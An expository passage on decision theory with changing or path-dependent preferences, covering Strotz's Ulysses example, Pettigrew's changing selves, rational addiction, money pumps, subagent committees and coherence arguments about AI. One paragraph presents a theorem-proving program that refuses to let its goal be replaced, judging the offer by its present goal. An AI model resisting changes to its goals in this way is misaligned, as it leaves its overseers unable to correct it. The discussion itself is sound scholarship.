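Hedges and colleagues accept that assigning utilities of 1 and 0 would work for the judge, and that we could redefine the diner's preferences in a similar way. They object that the modeller has to work out which choices meet the goal before assigning the utilities. A rule such as "vote for the winner" applies to any contest without this work. They cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people sometimes follow a rule of conduct without desiring its result. A utility function can reproduce such a person's choices without describing how they decide.

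## What if the path changes what the agent wants?

An agent whose wants change along the way, like the passenger who comes to want Boston, has to decide which wants to use when it evaluates a plan. It must also predict whether it will follow a plan it may no longer like.

### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz (1955) used this order as the epigraph to *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which presents a theory of people who don't carry out their own plans.

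Suppose Ulysses values the possible voyages as follows:

| Voyage | Utility before the song | Utility during the song |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the island untied and sail on | 10 | 0 |
| Pass the island tied to the mast | 8 | no choice left |
| Take a longer route and hear nothing | 5 | no song |
| Pass the island untied and steer for the Sirens | 0 | 10 |

A naive planner doesn't foresee his change of mind. He approaches the island untied, expecting to sail past, but steers for the Sirens when he hears their song. He ends up with a utility of 0 by his original standards.

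A committed planner removes the later choice. Tied to the mast, Ulysses gets 8.

A sophisticated planner predicts what he will do later and picks the best plan that he will carry out. Without a rope, he predicts that passing the island would end with the Sirens, so he takes the longer route, which is worth 5. With a rope, he would tie himself up and pass the island, which is worth 8. Strotz calls sophisticated planning "consistent planning" and holds that a planner who knows the future would always rather commit if he can.

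The sophisticated planner works backwards from the ends of the paths, as in the earlier planning examples, but with two utility functions. He uses the later one to predict his choice at the island and the present one to value that choice. If he is unsure how he will react, he can average the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a 90 per cent chance of resisting the song, passing untied is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so he should not tie himself up. Strotz thinks that uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities explains why people don't commit themselves more often.

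Ulysses could also try to stick to his plan by willpower. Machina's mother stuck to her plan when she gave Abigail the treat after the toss, but she still valued the whole decision tree as she had at the start, whereas Ulysses no longer does once he hears the song. Strotz denies that it is rational to obey a plan only because it used to be the best one.

### Changing one's mind without changing one's tastes

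In Strotz's own examples, a person's choice can change simply because time passes, without magic or an unexpected change of taste. Suppose someone gives enjoyment a weight of 1 today, 0.6 tomorrow and 0.5 the day after. They can have a treat worth 10 on Tuesday or one worth 15 on Wednesday. On Monday, the first treat counts for 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the second for 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so they plan to wait. On Tuesday, the first counts for 10 and the second for 0.6 × 15 = 9, so they take the first.

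Strotz proved that people are free from such reversals only if the weight falls by the same proportion with every day of delay, as it does with a fixed discount factor. He thought most people are born with weights that fall steeply at first, and that upbringing teaches some of them to plan as if the weights fell at a constant rate. Others commit themselves in advance, as Strotz did when he chose to receive his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though nine would have let him earn interest. Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions usually mean such changes of mind.

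The theory predicts these conflicts but doesn't determine which side is right. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", so a conflict between what a person wants on Monday and what they want on Tuesday raises the same problems as a conflict between two people. He suggested trusting a person's judgment about how to divide spending among dates that are all at least a couple of years away, because the person then has no nearby date to favor.

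That suggestion doesn't help when the choice itself changes what the person values.

### Two careers

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, discusses Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She would find police work frustrating now, but she expects that doing it would make her value conformity more, and that she would then like it. The following numbers describe a similar choice between careers P and Q:

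| | Career P | Career Q |
|---|---|---|
| Utility now | 4 | 6 |
| Utility after taking up that career | 9 | 5 |

If the agent judges by its present wants, it should choose career Q, which it now values at 6, over career P, which it now values at 4. If it judges by the wants it will have, it should choose P, because it would value P at 9 once in that career, but would value Q at only 5 once in Q.

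The agent can also average the two. If its present wants have weight *w* and its later wants have weight 1 − *w*, then

- P is worth 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*, and
- Q is worth 6*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + *w*.

P and Q are worth the same when *w*, the weight on present wants, is 2/3. With equal weights, P is worth 6.5 and Q 5.5. When *w* is 0.8, P is worth 5 and Q 5.8. With Pettigrew's numbers for Aneri, the switch happens at 5/7.

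More information about the careers would not settle this choice, because the agent already knows how it will feel in each one and the three methods still give different answers.

### Judging by present wants

Schwarz thinks the agent should judge by what it wants now. In *Aggregating utility across time*, he adds that an agent should treat its future self as it would treat a different agent. It then has to predict its later choices as it would any other part of the world, and a series of decisions becomes a single decision made now.

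This doesn't require the agent to ignore its future pleasures. In one of Pettigrew's examples, someone enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. If asked on Monday what they would like on Friday, they should say chocolate. On Monday they already want to enjoy what they eat on Friday, and only the flavour they enjoy more changes. Pettigrew's brother missed this when he refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated it.

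The method does protect goals other than the agent's own satisfaction. Suppose a program's goal is to prove theorems, and it expects to prove 50. Someone offers to replace this goal with an easy one, having a counter read 1. The new goal would be completely satisfied, but the program would prove no more theorems. The program judges the offer by its present goal, so accepting is worth 0 and refusing is worth 50, and it refuses. Like the sophisticated Ulysses, it uses the new goal only to predict what it would do after the change.

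One objection is that this gives a great deal of power to whichever self chooses first. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He favours this now, but knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If only his present wants count, he should sign, and the older Fernando has no say. Pettigrew worries that ignoring later values altogether leads to a kind of parochialism, in which people can never have good reason to outgrow what they care about now.

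Some people have such a reason among their present wants. Pettigrew's Giang values only seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with a friend who balances the two better. But many people are content with the values they have. Wants about wants can also change along with the wants themselves, which again raises the question of which to use.

Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with a more general defence of present wants. An agent's present utilities can already include how much it cares about satisfying its later wants. If the agent in our example gives its later wants a weight of one half, that weight is part of what it values now, and no further theory is needed.

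Pettigrew replies that this works only if utilities only summarize the agent's preferences. He thinks they measure the real strength of someone's desires. On this view, Aneri's desires at each time are separate from the values she should use to make a decision, and we need a theory to derive those values from her desires.

The two positions can recommend the same choices, but they differ over an agent who gives no weight to its later wants. On Moss's suggestion, we have no grounds to criticise the agent for this, while on Pettigrew's view we can at least ask whether it has chosen the right weights.

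### Judging by the wants one will have

Someone who takes career P will actually live with the job and will value it at 9, so it seems reasonable to count that value. The philosopher Krister Bykvist argued in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) that what is prudent doesn't depend on how you would have felt about a life you never lead.

Pettigrew considers a version in which people always want the same thing, which is to get what they endorse at the time. We score each moment of a life by how far the person is getting what they endorse then, and add up the scores. This gives the right answer about the ice cream, but Pettigrew has two objections to applying it everywhere.

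The first concerns Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will care a great deal about having written one and place little value on unfinished novels. Once she has finished, she will no longer care. She never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, so the sum gives her no reason to write. But it seems perfectly rational to work for years towards something one values throughout those years.

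The second is that the method makes it too easy to justify changing one's values. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would make a happy person abandon their goals, career and loved ones, but would raise their well-being over their lifetime. Suppose the agent choosing between careers could take such a pill. It now values the life that would follow at 0, but after taking the pill it would value that life at 10. If the agent judges by its later wants, it should take the pill. Averaging gives the pill a value of 10(1 − *w*), which exceeds career P's 9 − 5*w* only if *w* is below 0.2. A modest weight on present wants is therefore enough to reject this pill, but for any weight below 1, averaging would favor a pill with a high enough payoff.

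A simpler way to use later wants is to ask whether one will be glad of the choice. Every option can pass this test, or none can. Pettigrew's Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have a different one instead, but this is no reason to conceive now. Cheragh will regret her choice whether or not she writes her novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards above what the novel achieves, so she would regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay where they are and she will regret not writing it.

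Governments and companies can also create the approval they later cite. A nudge steers people's choices without removing any options, and one test of its legitimacy is whether people approve of it afterwards. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for changing selves I*, recommends that a person treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. His rule for choosing an option *a* is to maximise

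V(*a*) = Σ P(*h* | *a*) × [w₁(*h*)u₁(*h*) + … + wₙ(*h*)uₙ(*h*)].

Here *h* is a possible path, whose description includes what the agent wants at each time. The number uᵢ(*h*) is the utility the agent at time *i* assigns to the whole path, and wᵢ(*h*) is the weight of that self. The weights for each path add to 1. Past selves can have weight too.

Chinara's case is no longer a problem because each self judges the whole path. While writing, she assigns a high utility to a life in which she finishes the novel, and that judgment counts even though the finished novel comes later.

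The rule also covers uncertainty about what the agent will want. Suppose the two selves have equal weight, and the agent isn't sure that career P will change what it wants. P is worth 6.5 if the agent adapts and 4, its current value, if it doesn't. Q is worth 5.5, so the agent should choose P only if the chance of adapting is above 60 per cent, the point at which P's expected value is also 5.5 (0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 4).

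The probabilities come from the present self alone. Pettigrew argues that rational beliefs already take into account what we know about our beliefs at other times, while nothing similar is true of wants. If I decide for a group, the others have no reason to object to my using my own well-informed beliefs, because we all want those beliefs to be accurate, but they do have reason to object if I use only my own wants.

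His argument for averaging begins with the idea that a compromise should not be further from the parties than it needs to be. Three people rate an evening at the cinema and an evening of darts:

| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | Compromise A | Compromise B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

We can treat each pair of ratings as a point on a map. Compromise A is 5.8 from Omar, 8.2 from Pepijn and 2 from Quentin. Compromise B is closer to all three, at distances of 3.6, 5.4 and 1, so A is a bad compromise.

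The weighted averages of the three people's ratings are exactly the points in the triangle whose corners are those ratings. From any point outside the triangle, moving straight to the nearest point of the triangle brings us closer to every corner. Once we are in the triangle, every move takes us further from at least one corner. So only weighted averages avoid the fault of compromise A.

This depends on how we measure distance. Suppose we add up the differences in the ratings instead of measuring in a straight line. One self rates two options at 0 each, and another rates them at 10 each. A compromise that rates the first option at 10 and the second at 0 is then 10 away from each self. No other compromise is closer to both, even though this one is not a weighted average of their ratings.

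Pettigrew excludes this measure with a further condition. If two people rank a pair of options in the same order, swapping one person's ratings must increase the distance between the two people. Adding up differences violates this. Ratings of 10 and 7 are 5 + 3 = 8 away from ratings of 5 and 4, and swapping the first pair to 7 and 10 leaves the distance at 2 + 6 = 8. Someone might reject the condition, but adding up differences still looks unattractive, because in the earlier example it produces a compromise that strongly prefers the first option even though both selves are indifferent.

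The argument is for using a weighted average, but it doesn't determine the weights. Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to them. A self's weight could depend, for example, on how similar it is to the present self and how close it is in time.

### Putting the selves on one scale

An average also makes sense only if a utility of 9 means the same for the later self as for the present one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't guarantee this, because we can rescale or shift each self's utilities without changing that self's preferences. If we halve the later utilities in the career example, to 4.5 for P and 2.5 for Q, the weight at which the agent switches falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

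We could give every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that someone who imagines ever more horrible ways to suffer would get more utility from a lemon ice cream, because their worst outcome would get worse while its utility stayed at 0.

Another way to compare an agent's utilities before and after the change is to find something she values equally at both times. But the utility of a path covers everything that matters to Aneri, including her job, so she values every complete path differently after she joins the police. Even if she says she likes ice cream as much as ever, this shows at most that ice cream still adds as much utility to a path as it did before. That fixes the unit of her utility scale but not its zero point. The zero point matters because the two careers produce different later selves, and raising all the utilities of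 only one of them by the same amount could change the decision.

Pettigrew's own solution is to compare differences in utility. Suppose the agent now values career P at 4 and would value it at 9 if it came with long holidays. After some years in the career without long holidays, the agent judges that it values the career more than it used to, by as much as the holidays would have added at the start. Its later utility for the career is then 4 + 5 = 9. Two comparisons of this kind are enough to fix the whole scale of its later utilities.

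Making this comparison seems less demanding than measuring the absolute strength of a desire, but the self best placed to make it exists only after the choice. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand. The present agent can ask people who have already changed, or assign probabilities to several possible later utilities, but it may have little evidence to support either approach.

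### When the weights depend on the path

Pettigrew's formula allows different weights for different paths. We might use this to give less weight to a later self that has little in common with the present one. But with such weights, the formula can rank one option above another that is better for every self. Suppose option A is worth 4 to the present self and 10 to the later one, while option B is worth 3 and 9. If the present self's wants have a weight of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and the later self's wants have the remaining weight, then A scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 and B scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4.

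The result can also depend on how finely we describe the paths. Suppose career P is equally likely to change the agent mildly or drastically:

| Path | Present utility | Later utility | Weight of present wants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, mild change | 4 | 7 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| P, drastic change | 4 | 11 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Both merged into one path | 4 | 9 | 0.7 | 5.5 |

When the detailed description keeps the paths separate, P is worth 5.1, the average of 5.5 and 4.7. When the simpler description merges them, P is worth 5.5. If Q is worth 5.3, the agent chooses Q under the detailed description and P under the simpler one.

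Pettigrew discusses a related objection by the philosopher Matthias Hild, which doesn't rely on varying weights. In the example, a parent may adopt a girl called Sophie. When the description of the outcomes omits her temperament, adopting is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1. When it includes whether she is an introvert or an extrovert, adopting is worth 0.

However, this example includes a one-in-three chance that the parent becomes certain of Sophie's temperament and is wrong. With probabilities that fit the evidence, the detailed description also gives 2. Hild's objection is still sound in other cases, such as when the agent's later wants depend on facts it won't know at the time.

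Pettigrew's remedy is to describe each path so finely that no further detail would change its utility for any self. If the weights vary, the description must also include everything that affects them. This gives a definite answer, but the agent may have to consider details that only one of its possible later selves would care about.

### The economists' alternative: tastes that never change

Some economists deny that the agent's basic wants change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that we can explain habits, addiction and the effects of advertising with stable tastes. In their account, someone who listens to a lot of music builds up experience that helps them get more enjoyment from each further hour, but their underlying desire for that enjoyment stays the same.

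Becker and Kevin Murphy applied this idea to drugs in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). The agent's utility depends on present consumption and on a stock of past consumption, which plays the same role as the habit stock described earlier. The agent foresees how today's consumption will affect the stock. Suppose someone can smoke or abstain in each of two periods:

| | Abstain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|
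| Has not smoked before | 5 | 6 |
| Has smoked before | 1 | 4 |

Past smoking makes the person worse off whatever they do now, but it raises the benefit of smoking again from 1 to 3. If the second period has a weight of 0.4, smoking first is worth 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 and abstaining first is worth 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.4, so the person starts to smoke. With a weight of 0.9, smoking first is worth 9.6 and abstaining first is worth 10.4, so the person abstains.

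We could also say that smoking changed what the person wants. Both descriptions fit the choices in the table, so we need other observations to tell them apart.

Becker and Murphy's theory predicts that people react to future prices. Suppose the government announces a tax that will lower a smoker's utility by 2 units in the second period. With a weight of 0.4, smoking first is now worth 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and abstaining first is worth 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 7, so the person abstains before the tax takes effect. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found this kind of response in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), using American cigarette taxes that legislators had enacted but that had not yet taken effect.

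This is evidence that people look ahead, but not that their wants stay fixed. A sophisticated planner whose wants change also looks ahead. Gruber and Kőszegi built a model of smokers with conflicts like those in Strotz's theory, and it predicts the same response.

Accepting a loss to remove an option is a better test. A person with stable tastes and a constant discount rate expects to make the choice tomorrow that they want today, so they have no reason to accept one. Ulysses gives up 2 units of utility to remove an option. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Eleven per cent accepted. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't.

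These smokers don't fit the simple model of stable tastes, though a more complicated one might explain them. For example, someone with fixed preferences may find it unpleasant to resist a cigarette and pay to avoid the temptation. The 89 per cent who declined may have had stable tastes, but they may also have been naive or wanted to keep their options open. Some changes of taste also can't be detected by checking whether people keep to their plans. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* studies preferences that change without the agent ever having to revise its plan.

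The career example suggests another test. Suppose the agent has a fixed taste for satisfaction at work, and experience only makes it better at getting satisfaction from P. If the agent understands this, it should choose P from the start. If it fully expects to value P at 9 and still chooses Q, a stable taste for satisfaction doesn't explain its choice. An economist could add another stable taste, such as a taste for remaining the same kind of person, but then the theory rules out fewer possible choices. Pettigrew makes a similar point about Aneri. We can easily say what the ice cream eater wants throughout the week, but it's hard to say what Aneri wants throughout her career, except to get whatever she wants at the time.

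### Learning what one wants

The agent's wants might also stay the same while it learns more about them. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot introduced this idea, called adaptive utility, in the 1970s, and *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) developed its foundations. The agent is uncertain which utility function is its own, so it assigns probabilities to the candidates and learns more by trying things. Houlding argues that an agent who accepts the traditional axioms should maximise the expected value of its uncertain utility.

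Suppose someone knows that career Q is worth 6 a year to them, while career P is worth either 9 or 2, with equal probability. P is worth 5.5 on average, so for a single year they should choose Q. Over two years, if they can switch careers without loss after the first, they should try P first. The first year is worth 5.5 on average. In the second, they stay if P is worth 9 and move to Q if it is worth 2, for an average of (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5. The total is 13, compared with 12 for two years of Q.

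Here the agent doesn't have to choose between its present and later wants. The later self knows more about the same utility function, so the present self has reason to trust the later self, as it would a better-informed adviser.

An agent's forecasts can help us tell whether it is learning what it wants or changing what it wants. If it is only learning, its present estimate must equal the average of the estimates it expects to have later, as 5.5 is the average of 9 and 2. If it were certain that it would later estimate P's value at 9, it would raise its estimate from 4 immediately. The agent in the original career example expects its value for P to go from 4 to 9, so it can't regard the difference as a discovery about what it wanted all along.

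In practice, it is hard to tell whether an experience changed what someone wants or revealed what they already wanted. Someone who enjoys police work more than they expected may have discovered a taste for order or acquired one, and their memory of what they used to want may have changed too.

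## Can an agent that cares about the path be exploited, and does its utility predict anything?

Critics make two opposite complaints about agents with path-dependent utility. Some say that other people can exploit such an agent, for instance by charging it to travel in a circle. Others say that we can find a path utility to fit any behaviour, including paying to travel in a circle, so we learn nothing from hearing that an agent has one. The usual answer to the first complaint makes the second harder to answer.

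### Paying to end up where one started

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending up where it began but poorer.

Suppose the agent cares only about which city it is in and how much money it has. Its choices then imply that it prefers San Jose with $50 less to San Francisco with all its money, Berkeley with $100 less to San Jose with $50 less, and San Francisco with $150 less to Berkeley with $100 less. If its preferences were transitive, it would prefer San Francisco with $150 less to San Francisco with all its money. An agent that likes money has the opposite preference, so its preferences form a cycle.

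If its utility covers the whole path, the same choices may be sensible. The agent has returned to the same city, but its path now includes a round trip. If it values the trip at $200, it has gained the equivalent of $50.

Steven Byrnes gives a similar example in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021). A diner keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another. The diner is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they will eat, but if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, they are paying for entertainment.

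The traveller can also look like the victim of a money pump even when each fee they pay leaves them better off. Suppose they have a season ticket for either the New York line or the Boston line, and switching lines costs a fee that lowers the utility of that day's journey by 1. On Monday they arrive from Washington with a ticket for the Boston line and pay to switch. On Tuesday they arrive from Philadelphia and pay to switch back. They now have the original ticket and have paid two fees, but each time, paying the fee turned a journey worth 0 into one worth 9.

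More generally, suppose an agent has complete preferences over paths, satisfies the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. No other available policy is better by the agent's own standards, so nobody can exploit it in the relevant sense. Other people may still end up with its money, but only by giving it paths it values more. This no longer holds if the agent doesn't look ahead, or if its preferences change along the way, as Ulysses's do.

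### Missing preferences and committees

An agent with incomplete preferences needs a different defence. Wentworth offered one in *Why Subagents?* (2019), which starts with an agent choosing among four pizzas. The agent prefers pepperoni, mushroom or both toppings to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings to either alone. Like the earlier agent that kept whichever pizza it had, it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse.

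We can draw an arrow from each pizza to every pizza that the agent prefers to it. The arrows don't form a cycle, so nobody can charge the agent for going round one. We can therefore arrange the pizzas in a line with every arrow pointing forward and use their positions as utilities: cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. It matches every preference the agent has, but it also ranks mushroom above pepperoni. The agent has no preference between those two, so the opposite ranking would fit just as well.

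Wentworth's alternative is to represent the agent as a committee:

| Pizza | Member who wants pepperoni | Member who wants mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a trade only if it lowers no member's utility. Both members therefore accept any trade away from cheese, but one member or the other vetoes any trade between pepperoni and mushroom.

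The order dimension of the graph is the smallest number of committee members that reproduces exactly its arrows. Here it is 2, because a single member would have to rank one of the two toppings higher, or rank them equally and be willing to swap them freely. A finite committee always works if there are finitely many options and no cycles, but infinitely many options may require infinitely many members.

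Wentworth uses committees to explain path dependence. Once we split New York according to the city of departure, no trade leads from one of the two new states to the other, so Wentworth holds that the agent has no preference between them. Two members are enough to represent a traveller of this kind:

| Journey | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Washington – Boston | 0 | 2 |
| Washington – New York | 1 | 3 |
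| Philadelphia – New York | 2 | 0 |
| Philadelphia – Boston | 3 | 1 |

According to both members, exchanging a Boston ticket for a New York one increases utility after Washington, and the opposite exchange increases it after Philadelphia. The two members rank every pair of journeys from different cities differently. If the traveller does compare such journeys, and considers the two good ones equally good and the two bad ones equally bad, a single utility function is enough.

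Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Two markets may face the same prices but hold different portfolios, because past trades left different people rich. The distribution of wealth is a hidden state that prices don't show.

Suppose Alice wants only peppers and Bob wants only mushrooms, and together they own ten of each. An outsider offers five peppers for five mushrooms. If Alice owns the mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns the mushrooms and Alice owns the peppers, he refuses, because he doesn't want peppers and Alice has no mushrooms to trade for them. The total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function that depends only on the totals can explain both answers.

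*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* objects to describing states by their totals, because a market may value 25,000 more peppers for Alice differently from 25,000 more for Bob. If we describe each state by who owns what, the wealth distribution is no longer hidden. This is a fair reply to the claim that no utility function could exist, but the market may still have no preference between some of these more detailed states.

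### Why the committee might sign a contract

The researcher Nate Soares convinced Wentworth that such gaps are not harmless, and Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). John and David share a pizza and have the following utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

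Sometimes someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, and they accept if both prefer the new one. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes. Whether this helps both of them depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that over 100 evenings they are offered anchovy in exchange for mushroom 20 times and pepperoni in exchange for anchovy 60 times. If they give up both vetoes, they have 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 40 fewer anchovy and 60 more pepperoni. John gains 100 units of utility, but David loses 20, because −20 × 1 − 40 × 3 + 60 × 2 = −20.

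A lottery solves this problem. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third. On average they then accept 20 offers of each kind, so the expected number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. John and David each gain 20 units on average.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Here, the agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. They argue that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain from a randomised agreement of this kind. If preferences are incomplete but not strongly so, we can give the same utility to options the agent has no preference between. For example, after John gives up his veto, a utility function fits the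 pair's choices whether or not David gives up his.

The agent's preferences over the four pizzas in *Why Subagents?* aren't strongly incomplete, because the only missing preference is between pepperoni and mushroom, and those two compare the same way with each of the other pizzas. Under the later argument, the agent's preferences therefore stay as they are, and it counts as giving the two toppings equal utility.

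It does apply to the committee of journeys, because the agent prefers Washington – New York to Washington – Boston but doesn't compare either with Philadelphia – Boston. But here the members may gain nothing from an agreement. John and David benefit because some offers lead from mushroom to anchovy and others from anchovy to pepperoni, whereas no offer at the junction can change the city the traveller came from. The members can gain only if the traveller can sometimes choose between those cities, as at home, or if they can compensate each other in some other way, as traders in a market often can by writing contracts that transfer wealth.

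*Why Not Subagents?* presents its argument as an intuitive sketch and lists several conditions:

- John and David judge each trade only by the pizza it gives them, yet they look ahead when they sign the contract. This makes sense if a designer or evolution sets their preferences in advance.
- If they can make trades with future trades in mind, they may accept mushroom because vegetarians will give them sausage for it. The contract must then use the value of having a pizza at a given time, and the members may have to commit to a policy that responds to news.
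- They must agree about how likely the offers are. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though they could also bet with each other or buy insurance.
- They must be able to agree on a contract at all, although there may be many possible contracts and each member may want a different one.

The argument therefore gives many committees a reason to complete their preferences, but it doesn't show that every agent with incomplete preferences is making a mistake.

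### Is there a theorem behind the money pump?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. He calls a strategy dominated if another strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem includes no claim that an agent loses anything by violating its axioms. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they concern an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. To defend completeness, we need a money-pump argument, which rests on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

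Thornley distinguishes a gap in preferences from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to decide even after we add a dollar to the egg.

Suppose this person first chooses between taking the egg with a dollar and continuing. If they continue, they choose between the album and the egg alone. They don't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, so they may continue. They don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so they may then take the egg and end up without the dollar, which is worse than the option they turned down.

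Their preferences don't force them to do this. Thornley suggests they can avoid it by following a rule of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, a person who has passed up the egg plus a dollar must take the album.

If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which choices are coming, the rule never makes it act against its preferences. Suppose it turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The rule excludes B if B is worse than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A for two worse options.

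This rule makes choices depend on the path. The same person might take the egg alone if nobody had offered the dollar. Thornley's agent avoids losses by remembering what it turned down, so its past affects its choices even if it doesn't value the past.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a short-sighted veto rule. Under his own rule, an agent never ends up with a pizza worse than one it gave up. It may swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, but once it has given up pepperoni, it won't accept mushroom. It may still stop at anchovy. His proof assumes that the agent knows its future offers, but John and David face random ones, so the proof doesn't show whether a contract could improve their average result.

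Ngo quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defends coherence differently. He argues that strong, general optimisation should remove any wasteful behaviour that people could easily detect, so training or evolution would make an agent coherent even if no theorem required it. This is plausible for an agent that spends resources going in circles for no gain, but less convincing for Thornley's agent, whose gaps in preference needn't cause such waste.

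Wentworth and Lorell reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) that coherence concerns revealed preferences, which we infer from an agent's choices. An agent's behaviour reveals some preferences whatever is going on inside it. But Thornley's agent sometimes chooses the egg over the album and sometimes the album over the egg, depending on what it turned down before. We can call this inconsistent only if we decide that what it turned down isn't part of the outcome.

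### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah shows how much depends on that decision in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He starts with any policy that gives an action for every possible history. At each step, the agent gets a utility of 1 if it takes the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns 1 at every step, so the policy maximises this utility. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh used almost the same reward to teach a chosen policy.

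The construction needs a correction if actions can affect how long the history lasts. Suppose a robot breaks after ten steps if it twitches at every step, but lasts twenty if it rests once. Resting once then gives a total utility of 19, while always twitching gives only 10. We can fix this by giving a utility of 1 to complete histories that follow the policy and 0 to all others.

Shah applies the construction to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses an action whose name begins with A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. Each one maximises some utility function, and nobody can exploit it by the standards of that function, but none of them seems to have a goal.

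Shah disputes the argument that we should expect very intelligent AI systems to maximise expected utility, and that they will therefore pursue goals in dangerous ways. He points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories, so the conclusion needs a further premise. He doesn't deny that people may build systems with goals.

If we know the traveller's utility function in advance, it predicts that someone coming from Washington will choose New York, so it is not empty in this way. The problem arises when we see the behaviour first and can then choose any utility function that fits it. Each of the following replies limits that choice.

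### Caring only about the final state

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, an agent moves through a series of states until a fixed final time, and only the final state has value. The agent's current state and action determine the next state, and its policy may depend on the current state and the time.

If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case. One example is always staying put when the agent could move from any state to any other. Staying in a state is optimal only if no other state is more valuable. Since this is true of every state, they must all have the same value.

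The general proof works backwards from the final states, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. Suppose the agent can go to either *x* or *y* from each of two states at the same time step, and it chooses *x* from one and *y* from the other. If both choices are optimal, *x* and *y* must have equal value, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. If chains of such pairs connect all the final states, those states must all have the same value.

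If they don't, we can group the final states that must have equal value. The policy's remaining choices rank some groups above others without forming a cycle, so we can order the groups and give each a different value. The policy is optimal for those values.

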